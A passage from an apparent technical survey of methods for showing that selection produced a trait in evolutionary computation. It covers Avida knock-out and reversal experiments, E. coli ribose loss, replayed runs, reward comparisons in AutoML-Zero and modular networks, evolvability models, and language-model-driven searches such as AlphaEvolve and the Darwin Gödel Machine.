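In these runs, copying changed each instruction with probability 0.0025, and the 25 possible replacements were equally likely, so a specific change had a probability of 0.0001. If the first mutation halves fitness, a specific pair of mutations will arise about twice in every 100 million births. In a population of 3,600, that is about once in 14,000 generations, slightly less than the length of a run. There are many possible pairs, so it isn't surprising that a few of the runs produced one. Barton and Zuidema point out that most real organisms have much lower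 mutation rates per site, which would make these pairs much rarer.

In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) later tested how much harmful mutations matter across whole runs in Avida. They compared ordinary populations with ones in which they blocked harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness, which is further evidence that some harmful mutations lead to improvements that a population would otherwise miss.

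### Removing instructions one at a time

Lenski and colleagues also tested how much of the genome EQU depended on. They used the first organism to perform EQU in the detailed run, which had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with a null instruction, which does nothing, and recorded which functions the organism could still perform. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU.

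Of the 35 instructions necessary for EQU, 22 were also necessary for at least one simpler function. Eight of the 35 came from the original program, and the other 27 arose by mutation. All but one of those 27 were in the lineage before any of its members could perform EQU.

EQU therefore can't explain why those 26 instructions first spread, but it can explain why they remained, since an organism that lost any of them would have lost most of its energy. A knock-out shows what a part does now, which may differ from what it did when it arose. Biologists call a feature that has acquired a new use an exaptation.

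Reversing a mutation comes closer to testing whether selection favored it than knocking out the new instruction does, because reversal compares the new instruction with the one it replaced. Suppose a mutation replaces a working instruction with another that works equally well. Reversing the mutation changes nothing, which correctly shows that it gave no advantage, even though knocking out the new instruction destroys the function and makes the mutation look important.

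Reversing a mutation can also mislead if the researcher does it in a much later organism. Later mutations may depend on a change that was neutral when it arose, so undoing it now causes damage. To learn why a mutation first spread, it is better to compare the organism in which it arose with its parent, as Lenski and colleagues did at each step on the line of descent.

Single knock-outs can also miss parts that matter. In the 23 genotypes that first performed EQU, the number of instructions that seemed necessary for it ranged from 17 to 43. The 17 was suspicious because the shortest handwritten program needed 19. That genome turned out to be partly redundant, so removing one instruction at a time did not reveal everything that contributed to EQU.

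If a program contains two complete copies of a routine, removing an instruction from either copy has no effect, because the other copy still works. A researcher who tested each instruction separately would conclude that the routine was useless. Removing instructions in pairs would reveal the two copies, but a genome of 60 instructions has 1,770 pairs, and a third copy would hide the routine again. Single knock-outs therefore give only a minimum count of the instructions that contribute to a trait.

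### Taking away the reward

A mutation that creates EQU usually has other effects, and one of these could be why it spreads. Twenty of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function, and 13 made copying less efficient. But eight also added another function, and three made copying more efficient.

To separate these effects from the benefit of EQU, the researchers worked out what each mutation would have done to fitness if EQU had earned no reward. Twenty of the 23 would have been harmful. In the detailed run, for example, the mutation destroyed AND, which would have cut the energy supply to a quarter.

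This is strong evidence of selection for EQU in those 20 cases, because the organism and all its other abilities stay the same in the comparison. The other three mutations would have been beneficial even without a reward for EQU, so EQU could have spread with them anyway, although the reward made their advantage much larger.

The calculation is possible because EQU has its own entry in the list of rewards. When a trait has no separate entry in the score, as with hopping, the researcher has to change the robot instead, and it may be difficult to remove the hop without changing the rest of the robot's stride.

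The calculation also starts from an organism that already performs EQU, so it doesn't show what made EQU likely to evolve. For that, the researchers ran new populations with different rewards:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 | 46% |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 | 34% |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 | 0% |

The second row combines 36 sets of rewards, with ten populations for each. Eight of the sets left out one simpler function and 28 left out a pair. EQU evolved at least once under every set, so no single function or pair was essential. The gap between 46% and 34% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

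EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded, even though those populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million) than populations rewarded for all nine functions (12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues had expected EQU to be rarer under these conditions, because selection would not preserve the simpler functions from which it could be built. The results support this explanation and show that rewarding a trait may not be enough to produce it, even when the trait would be very valuable.

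### Why unused functions disappear

A researcher can't knock out a trait that a lineage has already lost, but can examine the mutation that removed it. Ostrowski did this in an Avida experiment with Ofria and Lenski, described in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms* (2005).

Biologists have two main explanations for the loss of unused traits. In mutation accumulation, the function no longer affects fitness, so selection doesn't remove mutations that break it, and eventually one spreads by drift or hitchhiking. In antagonistic pleiotropy, the mutation that breaks the function also raises fitness in the new environment. For example, it might save time the organism spent on a useless calculation, or improve another function that uses the same code.

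Ostrowski started with ten organisms from populations that had evolved with rewards for all nine functions. Each could perform EQU and at least five of the others. Each organism founded ten new populations in an environment that rewarded only EQU. This time an organism earned the reward every time it performed EQU, and many evolved to do so tens or hundreds of times in a lifetime.

Whenever a lineage permanently lost an unused function, Ostrowski checked whether the mutation responsible had raised fitness. Across all 100 populations, 470 mutations on the lines of descent removed a function, and 167 of them (36%) were beneficial, compared with 24% of the other mutations on these lines. Mutations that removed a function were significantly more likely to be beneficial in descendants of seven of the ten starting organisms.

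Each explanation therefore accounted for some of the losses, in proportions that also depended on the mutation rate. Ostrowski repeated the experiment with rates ten times lower and three times higher, changing the length of the runs so that each lineage would accumulate about the same number of mutations. Between the lowest rate and the highest, the average number of beneficial mutations per population that removed a function fell from 1.9 to 1.4, while the number of neutral and harmful ones rose from 2.8 to 3.2.

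A beneficial mutation may remove a function without the loss itself being the benefit. A mutation that broke OR might have spread because it improved EQU. In that case there was selection of the loss of OR, but selection for better EQU. Ostrowski's classification did not separate such cases from those in which the loss itself helped. To separate them, one could build an organism that has lost OR but performs EQU exactly as before, then see whether it copies itself any faster.

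### Why some unused functions stay

Only seven of the 100 populations lost every unused function. The ten populations descended from Ancestor3, one of the starting organisms, all kept both AND and OR. Ostrowski ran ten more populations from Ancestor3 with no rewards, not even for EQU, and they lost every function. Mutation could therefore destroy AND and OR, and something about the reward for EQU had protected them.

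Knock-outs showed that every instruction Ancestor3 needed for AND or OR was also necessary for EQU, so mutations that damaged these functions tended to damage EQU as well. Across the ten starting organisms, unused functions were most likely to survive when they needed no instructions of their own, and their chances fell quickly as the number of such instructions increased.

Some unused functions even became more frequent. By the end of the experiment, organisms in the ten populations from Ancestor3 performed AND between 77 and 208 times in a lifetime, without any reward for it. There was clearly selection of AND but no selection for it, because it had increased as a result of organisms performing EQU more often. A Price equation calculation would probably still have found a positive covariance between AND and fitness, and a comparison of separate runs would have found the same increase in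 all ten.

Single knock-outs would have been misleading here too. Any knock-out that destroyed AND in Ancestor3 also destroyed EQU, which lowered fitness. A researcher who didn't know the rewards could easily have concluded that AND was valuable.

A better test would find a change that removes AND and leaves EQU intact. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports a later experiment in which such changes evolved. In an environment that rewarded EQU and penalised AND, 47 of 100 populations lost AND. In the 46 cases where the researchers could measure the effect, the mutation that removed AND was beneficial in that environment. Tests with null instructions had missed these changes because they can only remove an instruction, while a mutation can also replace it with a different working one, and earlier mutations can rearrange the code first.

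### The loss of ribose use in *E. coli*

In one case involving bacteria, researchers measured both the mutation rate and the advantage of losing a function. Twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* evolved in a laboratory medium with the sugar glucose as food. Within 2,000 generations, all twelve had lost the ability to use another sugar, ribose.

Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001), in *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations*, tested whether selection could explain such a consistent result. They isolated seven new mutants that could not use ribose and had them compete with the strain they came from. The mutants were about 1% to 2% fitter.

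The mutants had lost part or all of a group of genes needed to use ribose, but another, undetected mutation might have caused their advantage. The researchers therefore restored the missing genes in two mutants, which eliminated the advantage. They also deleted the genes from another strain by a different method, and that strain gained an advantage. Together, these tests show that the deletion itself was beneficial.

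But the mutation was also unusually common. The ribose genes sat next to a short piece of DNA that can copy itself to new places in the genome, and this piece caused frequent deletions. About 5 in every 100,000 cells lost the ability to use ribose in each generation. At that rate, mutation alone would have removed the ability from about 10% of cells after 2,000 generations. If losing it also gave cells a 1% advantage, the expected share without it would be above 99%, as long as no other mutations interfered.

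Cooper (2000) analyzed the same data earlier in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* and concluded that the loss also involved hitchhiking with other beneficial mutations that had larger effects. A 1% or 2% advantage would not protect ribose mutants from competitors with a much better mutation. But deletions were so common that the competitors' descendants would soon produce ribose mutants too. This helps explain why all twelve populations lost the ability to use ribose.

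How much selection and mutation each contributed to the loss of other abilities is less clear. Three of the twelve populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the rest. If mutation accumulation were the main cause, these three should have lost abilities much faster. Cooper found no significant difference over 20,000 generations, and most losses occurred early, when beneficial mutations were spreading fastest. Both results are evidence for antagonistic pleiotropy.

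*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, a later study that followed the populations to 50,000 generations, reached the opposite conclusion. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured an ability. In the later study, the populations shared fewer losses when it measured how fast they grew on each food than when it measured their respiration. The longer period may matter too, since beneficial mutations became less frequent while neutral ones kept accumulating.

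### Restarting a run from its ancestors

Knock-outs and reversals show what a mutation does in a particular organism, but not how it changed what was likely to evolve later. To study this, researchers can restart evolution many times from an ancestor and from its descendants, and count how often a trait appears from each starting point.

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used this method in a version of Avida where organisms follow a path by reading cues and responding with the correct move. The cues for left and right turns are random numbers that differ between organisms, so a genome can't encode them and each organism has to learn them during its lifetime. Of 200 runs, 16 ended with organisms that could learn.

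The researchers chose four lineages that had evolved learning. They started 50 new runs from every 50th step of each lineage and gave each run as much time as the original run had left at that step. They then found the part of each lineage where the probability of learning had risen most and started another 50 runs from every step in that part.

In each lineage, one step raised the probability that learning would evolve by 36 to 64 percentage points. Two of these steps were neutral when they occurred, one was harmful and one was beneficial. Learning appeared 8 to 91 steps later.

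In one lineage, for example, a neutral mutation at step 484 made an important instruction redundant, so a later mutation could replace that instruction with a right turn without breaking the program. Of the new runs that started with the neutral mutation, 92% evolved learning. In another lineage, the key mutation was harmful because it destroyed a limited form of learning that worked for only some cues. But it also changed how the organism compared cues, which later allowed learning to work for all of them.

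A mutation can therefore be decisive for a trait even if selection did not favour it when it arose. Selection could not have favoured the mutation at step 484 for its role in learning, because no organism in the lineage could learn until step 537. A test of its effect on fitness at the time would have suggested it was unimportant.

The probability of learning could also fall. A different neutral mutation in the first lineage, at step 432, had already raised it above 50%, but by step 480 it had fallen to about 20%. Ferguson and Ofria think the lineage had code that would have been useful for learning, but later mutations broke that code because it wasn't yet doing anything.

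With 50 runs from each step, some apparent jumps will be due to luck. If the true probability is 50% at two neighbouring steps, the difference between their results has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The researchers counted increases of at least 25 points as jumps. Over 50 to 100 steps, luck alone would produce at least one such increase roughly a quarter to half of the time. The largest jumps in the four lineages, of 36 points or more, are much harder to attribute to luck. But four lineages are too few to show how common such jumps are, especially since the researchers mostly picked lineages that reached learning in the fewest steps.

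How a researcher restarts a run also affects the result. Ferguson and Ofria began each new run with a single organism from the winning line, so the rest of the original population could not outcompete its descendants. In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson (2026) compared this approach with restarting from a full copy of the population. They used a simple system of 20-bit genomes and measured how often populations reached maximum fitness. Runs that started from the winning line succeeded too often, because they gave its members an advantage they lacked in the original run. Runs that started from the most common genotype did not succeed often enough. They recommend saving the full population where possible.

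Full copies would also let a researcher test directly for selection on a trait. The researcher could restart many runs from just after a single organism acquired the trait and count how often that organism's descendants take over. In a population of 3,600, the descendants of an organism with no advantage would take over about once in 3,600 runs, so five takeovers in 100 runs would be very strong evidence of an advantage. Since the advantage might come from something else in the same genome, the researcher should then repeat the runs with only the trait's mutation reversed. If the organism's descendants took over just as often, the trait was probably a passenger.

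## Changing what is rewarded and repeating the run

Knock-outs and reversals change the organism, but a researcher can change the reward instead. The researcher runs the algorithm many times under each of two rewards, with the same starting population, mutation rate and population size, and a new random seed for every run. The researcher then counts how many runs under each reward end with the trait. The EQU experiment used this design to compare populations with and without rewards for simpler functions.

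Each run counts as one observation, however many programs it contains. All the programs in a final population may have inherited the same loop from one ancestor, so a thousand copies are evidence of a single event. If the loop becomes common in 20 separate runs, it has spread 20 times.

### Programs that learn

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used this design on programs that learn to classify small images. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made a prediction, and one that used the right answer to adjust the memory. The instructions were basic mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or taking a sine. The algorithm repeatedly picked ten programs at random, copied the most accurate one with a mutation, and deleted the oldest program in the population. Each run used 1,000 of these populations, but because they exchanged programs, the whole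 run counts as one observation.

Some of the project's searches began with empty programs. To study the effects of different tasks, the researchers instead started every population with a working neural network and changed the conditions under which programs learned.

In one experiment, programs had only 80 training examples and went through them 100 times. Some searches evolved a "noisy ReLU". A ReLU is a common step in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero, and the noisy version adds random numbers first. This noise can stop a network from memorising a small set of examples.

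In another experiment, programs had 800 examples but went through them only 10 times. These searches evolved learning-rate decay, so the network's weights change by large amounts early in training and smaller amounts later. In one evolved program, the learning rate starts at 0.37, and the program replaces it with its arctangent after every example. After 10 passes through the 800 examples, the rate is about 0.014.

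A third experiment used ten classes of image instead of two. Most of the evolved programs calculated their learning rate from the average of the network's weights, and the researchers did not know why.

| Condition | Trait | Searches with the trait | Controls with the trait | One-sided *p* (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Noisy ReLU | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.002 |
| Short training | Learning-rate decay | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
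| Ten classes | Learning rate based on weights | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Real and Liang (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, a shorter account for general readers, compare the tasks to a habitat that guides what evolves.

### Comparing the counts

The *p*-values in the table are recalculations. In the first comparison, eight of the 60 searches evolved a noisy ReLU. If the amount of data made no difference, those eight could be any of the 60, and the probability that all of them are among the 30 with little data is

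30/60 × 29/59 × 28/58 × … × 23/53 ≈ 0.0023.

Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the p-value to 0.0046. Real and colleagues give *p* < 0.0005. They may have used a normal approximation that estimates the error from the two observed proportions, which gives 0.00048. This approximation works badly here because it treats the control's zero as having no error. The published values for the other two comparisons are also a little lower than the exact ones, but the differences found in those comparisons are too large for this to matter.

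The control may be able to produce a noisy ReLU even though none of its 30 searches did. If 9.5% of control searches produced one in the long run, a set of 30 would contain none about 5% of the time.

An experiment with few runs can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a trait evolves in 27% of runs under one reward and never under the other. With ten runs under each reward, at least four must have the trait for a one-sided *p* below 0.05, which has about a 26% chance of happening. With 30 runs under each, five are enough, and the chance rises to about 93%. An experiment with ten runs under each reward would therefore probably have missed the noisy ReLU.

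### Traits chosen after seeing the results

Fisher's test assumes that the researcher chose the trait before looking at the runs being counted. Real and colleagues found their traits by looking for pieces of code that reappeared in independent searches. They say they did the 30 repeats to find out whether the noisy ReLU had appeared by luck, which suggests they had already noticed it. But they don't say whether the searches in which they noticed it are among the 30.

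If one of the eight successful searches suggested the trait, we should leave that search out. That gives 7 of 29 against 0 of 30, and the one-sided *p* rises to 0.005. Leaving out two raises it to 0.009. The result is weaker but still fairly good evidence.

A bigger risk is looking at many traits and reporting the one with the clearest difference. If someone checks 100 unrelated pieces of code, each appearing in 8 of the 60 searches for reasons unconnected with the amount of data, there is about a 20% chance that at least one appears only in the searches with little data. This objection doesn't apply to learning-rate decay, because even with a million unrelated candidates, the chance that any of them would show a split as extreme as 30 to 3 is about one in 20 million.

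A researcher can use some runs to find a trait, write down a rule for recognising it, and then count how often it appears in runs with new seeds. The rule is needed because evolved programs can do the same thing in many ways, and a judge who expects to find the trait can easily be more generous in counting it. Whoever judges the programs should not know which reward produced them.

### Knock-outs and knock-ins

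Real and colleagues took reappearance as a sign that a piece of code might be useful, then tested the code with knock-outs. Their clearest figures are for the best program from the searches that began with empty programs. They removed each of six interesting pieces of its code in turn and retuned all the program's constants before measuring its accuracy. Without retuning, a removal might seem harmful only because the remaining constants suited the old program.

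Removing four of the pieces lowered accuracy:

- Averaging the weights over training: 4.11 percentage points
- Multiplying two noisy versions of the input together: 1.46 points
- Scaling each weight update to a standard size: 1.20 points
- Adding noise to the input: 0.16 points

Removing either of the other two made no significant difference. The researchers count the noise as useful, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because the same program's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points between random seeds.

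They then did knock-ins, inserting a piece of code into a simpler program to see whether it helps there too. All four pieces helped. A knock-out can make code look important when the rest of the program has merely come to depend on it. If the code also improves a program that evolved without it, this dependence is much less likely to be the explanation.

Like the knock-outs in Avida, these tests show what the code does now, not why it spread, and the figures don't cover the three traits in the table. Knocking out the noisy ReLU under both amounts of data would also be useful, because the counts would make sense if the ReLU helps only when data is scarce.

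### When every run agrees

If learning-rate decay had appeared in all 30 short-training searches and nobody had run a control, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but the repetition wouldn't show that selection favoured the decay. Variation bias also acts in every run, which is why the cellular automaton rules gathered around λ = 1/2 even without selection.

Variation bias can determine the outcome even when selection is strong. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, considers a population that can evolve towards either of two beneficial variants, A or B. If mutations are rare, the odds that A takes over first are

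(mutation rate to A / mutation rate to B) × (A's chance of taking over / B's chance of taking over).

If mutation produces variant A 16 times as often as variant B, but B has twice the advantage, the odds are 16 × 1/2, or 8 to 1, in favour of A. A therefore wins in about 89% of runs, despite being the worse variant. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, Stoltzfus made selection up to 200 times stronger for both variants, and the odds hardly changed.

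Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found the same effect in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins used to illustrate evolution. They gave a population of 500 two possible improvements, the better of which arose by mutation only about 2% as often as the other. In 1,000 simulations for each combination of fitness advantages, the better form was rarely the first to take over. It usually had not appeared by then, so making it fitter could not have helped. A researcher who saw hundreds of runs end with the same figure could easily mistake it for the best one available.

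A simple check is whether the trait was already common in the first generation. *Morphological Evolution* reports that evolved robots often had tree-like bodies, but that most of the randomly generated bodies at the start were tree-like too. The paper interprets this as a sign that the way the robots develop favours such bodies, although selection probably also affected the final population.

Comparing runs under two rewards gives better evidence because the mutation bias is the same in both sets. In the formula, the ratio of mutation rates therefore cancels when we divide one set of odds by the other. Suppose a second reward gives A twice the advantage of B. The odds become 16 × 2, or 32 to 1, which is four times what they were. Only selection can account for this change.

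But a strong mutation bias can also hide the effect of selection. If the odds in favour of A are 8 to 1 under the first reward and 32 to 1 under the second, we would expect A to win about 27 of 30 runs and 29 of 30 runs, respectively. Few researchers would notice that difference, although the two rewards favour opposite variants. Putting both variants in the starting population would help. When Stoltzfus started each at a frequency of 0.5%, mutation bias had essentially no effect.

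Mutation rates cancel out of the comparison only while the two sets of runs have similar genomes. After a few takeovers, populations under different rewards may contain different programs, and mutations that produce A may be likely in one set and nearly impossible in the other. The reward would still be responsible for the difference in counts, but it might have caused it by favouring another trait that makes A easy to reach.

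### A cost on connections

A network is modular if its nodes form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether networks become modular when connections are costly. Their networks received a pattern of eight pixels and had to indicate whether the left and right halves each contained an object. The task is easy to divide because a network can check each half separately and then combine the answers.

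In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, but the algorithm considered connection length in only 25% of its comparisons, so accuracy mattered more. Each run had 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. The researchers examined the most accurate network from each run. They also measured how quickly networks with perfect accuracy adapted to a related task, which was to report an object on either side.

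| Measure | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median time to adapt to the related task | 65 generations | 3 generations |

Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the difference between 56% and 0%.

Several controls make other explanations less likely. To test whether any second objective would have had this effect, the researchers replaced the cost with a random number for each network. That did not make the networks more modular. They also made mutations remove connections up to ten times as often as they added them. Without the cost, this bias in variation was not enough to reduce the number of connections or produce modular networks.

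The modularity score partly measures how few connections a network has. The method searches for the division into groups that gives the highest score, and in a sparse network, connections cluster in more places by chance. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated random ten-node networks, which scored an average of 0.28 with 20 connections and 0.14 with 50. Correcting for the number of connections removed the difference.

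The networks that evolved with a penalty on connections had fewer of them, so some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 may come from this effect. But the effect can't easily explain why the modules matched the task. If each of the eight inputs fell into one of two modules at random, the left and right inputs would end up in separate modules in only about 1 network in 128, far less than the observed 56%.

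### Was modularity itself favoured?

The selection code compared networks by accuracy and wiring cost, and if neither network was better, it chose the one whose scores were less common in the population. It never used the modularity score, so two networks with the same accuracy and cost had the same expected number of offspring, however modular they were. The code selected for low wiring cost, and Clune and colleagues describe modularity as a by-product.

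They also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, including many that had high connection costs and were not modular. But nearly all the accurate networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. This makes sense for a task with two separate halves, since a network can lose most of the connections between the halves without losing accuracy.

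Modularity could still have helped a lineage over several generations. A mutation in a modular network tends to affect only one part, so the network's offspring may keep more of its accuracy. To test this, a researcher could pair networks with equal accuracy and cost but different modularity, mutate each many times, and compare the offspring. If the more modular networks had better offspring, modularity would be helping their descendants, even though it gave the networks themselves no extra offspring.

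Modular networks can also evolve without a penalty on connections. Espinosa-Soto evolved model gene networks that first had to produce one pattern of gene activity and later two. Modularity rose well above the level expected for random networks with the same number of connections, although the networks did not lose connections. The rise was larger in sparse networks. So changing the reward can show that one kind of selection produces a trait, but another kind may produce it too.

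The cause of the faster adaptation is less certain. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, a follow-up that confirmed the effect of connection costs, suggests that having few connections could explain some or all of the advantage. The original comparison also kept the connection cost in place after the task changed, so the networks that adapted in 3 generations differed from the others both in their structure and in still being selected for fewer connections. Having each kind of network adapt both with and without the cost would separate the effects of these two differences.

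### Evolvability without pressure to adapt

Lehman and Stanley (2013), in *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, studied whether evolvability, the capacity to produce varied offspring, can increase when no organism is better than another at any task. In their simplest model, an organism has only a position on a grid, which represents its way of life, and a probability of moving to a neighbouring square, which is its evolvability. Mutations are equally likely to raise or lower this probability.

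The researchers first let 40,000 organisms evolve by drift alone. The average evolvability of the organisms did not change significantly over 50 runs. But when they averaged the organisms in each square and then averaged the squares, evolvability seemed to rise. Organisms that rarely move stay crowded near the starting square, while those that move often spread across many squares with few organisms in each, so averaging by square gives the organisms that move often more weight.

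The same mistake is possible with evolved programs. A researcher who picks one program for each type of behaviour will get a sample that is more evolvable than the population as a whole. This way of sampling can create an apparent trend even when the average program has not changed.

In a second model, every organism had two offspring, but each square had room for only five organisms. When a square had too many, the survivors were picked at random. The population started from a single organism, and this time the average evolvability of the whole population rose. Lehman and Stanley conclude that evolvability can increase without any pressure to outcompete others.

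That conclusion is correct in their sense of competition, but it doesn't rule out selection. Suppose an organism is in a full square next to an empty one. If it stays, about one of its two offspring survives, and if it moves to the empty square, both survive. An organism that moves with probability 0.05 can therefore expect 1.05 surviving offspring, and one that moves with probability 0.10 can expect 1.10. Evolvability raises fitness at the edge of the occupied area, so there is selection for it. Lehman and Stanley say that finding new squares indirectly rewards evolvability, and that they would expect no increase in evolvability if every square were full from the start.

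They also tested robots that moved through a maze. Where a robot stopped determined its niche, and each niche had limited room. In control runs, the computer assigned niches at random, so a robot could not reliably reach an empty niche by behaving differently. Over 50 runs of each kind, evolvability became significantly higher when niches depended on behaviour. This is a fairer comparison than the one between the two grid models, which also differed in population size and growth.

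Neither kind of run rewarded robots for solving the maze, so a researcher who looked only for a score might have concluded that there was no selection.

Other conditions can favour evolvability more directly. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found that some self-copying programs evolved genomes in which mutations readily restored adaptations to earlier environments, while others evolved higher mutation rates, which helped in entirely new ones. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a related result in bacteria that had to keep switching between two states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a switch. The rise in Lehman and Stanley's models shows that evolvability can increase without a changing environment. It doesn't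 show how much of the increase in other systems has the same cause.

### What else a new reward changes

Changing the reward often changes more than the pressure the researcher meant to change. In AutoML-Zero's first comparison, the programs had 80 examples and the controls had 800. Both groups went through their examples 100 times, so the programs trained for 8,000 steps and the controls for 80,000. The noisy ReLU might therefore be a response to short training rather than to scarce data.

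The second experiment could help settle this. Its programs had 800 examples and went through them 10 times, so they also trained for 8,000 steps. If noisy ReLUs were rare in those searches too, scarce data would be the better explanation. Testing this would only require counting noisy ReLUs in the programs already saved.

Longer training also makes each program slower to test. The project's searches generally ran for five days. If the controls had the same time, they probably tested far fewer programs and had fewer chances to find either trait. The researcher could compare the searches once each has tested the same number of programs, or check whether the counts in the controls were still rising at the end.

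The ten-class experiment also needed different code for the starting network, because predictions and correct answers had to be lists of numbers instead of single numbers. A mutation that connects the weights to the learning rate may have been more likely to arise in one version than in the other. If so, mutation bias does not cancel out when the two versions are compared, and the 24 to 0 result is weaker evidence of selection than its tiny *p*-value suggests. A researcher could check by making many random mutations to both starting programs and counting how often the trait appears.

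Mutation can also change during a run, even if its settings stay the same. Clune and colleagues set mutation to alter the strength of about two connections per network, whatever the network's size. Each connection had about a 10% chance of changing in a network with 20 connections, and about a 3% chance in a network with 60. The connection cost favoured smaller networks, so it made each remaining connection more likely to mutate.

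Counting only successful runs can also distort the comparison. To get 50 perfect networks for the adaptation test, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without it. The test compared the most successful 45% of one group with the most successful 16% of the other. If the trait affects which runs succeed, or if another factor affects both the trait and success, such a comparison can show a difference that doesn't exist across all the runs, or hide one that does.

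Trying several strengths of the reward can help separate the intended pressure from these side effects. Clune and colleagues varied how often selection considered connection cost, up to every comparison, and the networks still became modular. A researcher could also switch the reward off halfway through some runs. If the trait then declines while the population size and mutation settings stay the same, the reward was probably maintaining it. If the trait remains, selection may be preserving it for another reason, or it may be hard for mutation to remove.

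## Searches in which a language model writes the variants

In the experiments described so far, most new variants came from random changes, such as flipping a bit or swapping two branches of a program. Many newer systems instead use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write each variant. Researchers can look for selection in these systems too, but several of the methods above assume that mutations are random with respect to fitness, and a language model's edits often aren't.

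### AlphaEvolve and its open versions

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
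2. It puts these programs into a prompt with their scores and some instructions.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program enters the database with its score.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but a follow-up paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as later open-source systems.

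### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. They started with one simple agent and had it modify its own code, while the language models it used stayed the same. After the search had produced 80 new agents, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on 50 programming exercises from the Polyglot benchmark.

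The system keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code. An agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

If neither has children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. A researcher could use the selection formula and the archive's records to calculate each agent's expected offspring and apply the Price equation.

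Because the archive never deletes a working agent, a trait that the first agent lacked can never spread to the whole population. Researchers therefore tend to study the best agent's ancestors instead of the make-up of the final population.

The system's successors include the Huxley-Gödel Machine, *Hyperagents* (2026) and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify based on the performance of both the agent and its descendants. *Hyperagents* lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates improvements, although its main experiments keep the rule for choosing parents fixed.

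### Edits that reflect the model's training

A language model tends to propose techniques that were common in its training data, so variation bias alone can make a trait common. AlphaEvolve evolved one program to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. The program began with Adam, a standard optimisation method, and ended with AdamW, a popular variant. Novikov and colleagues show the same change in an illustration of an unrelated task, image classification, where the model's stated reason is that AdamW is "generally a better choice than Adam".

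Selection may have favoured AdamW in the matrix program, but the edits alone could also explain its presence. If each edit has a 10% chance of replacing Adam with AdamW, and no edit changes it back, 79% of lineages will have AdamW after 15 edits, even without selection.

Such habits can be very strong. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) had several language models write a rule for choosing parents, 126 times for each model and setup. In the two setups where the models couldn't look things up, all but one model wrote tournament selection every time. The exception often wrote a newer method instead, in 86% of cases in one of those setups. A trait that appears in every run may therefore reflect the model that wrote the code more than what the score rewarded.

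Gaps in the model's knowledge can also limit a search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that on a molecular prediction task, evolution using only the model's own knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to only 0.797. Adding a step that researched the problem raised it to 0.815.

### Edits that respond to the score

AlphaEvolve's prompts include scores, so the model can propose changes aimed at raising them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and the benchmark's private tests for that task, then suggests an improvement to the agent's general abilities. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents and found no sign that they had memorised the tests.

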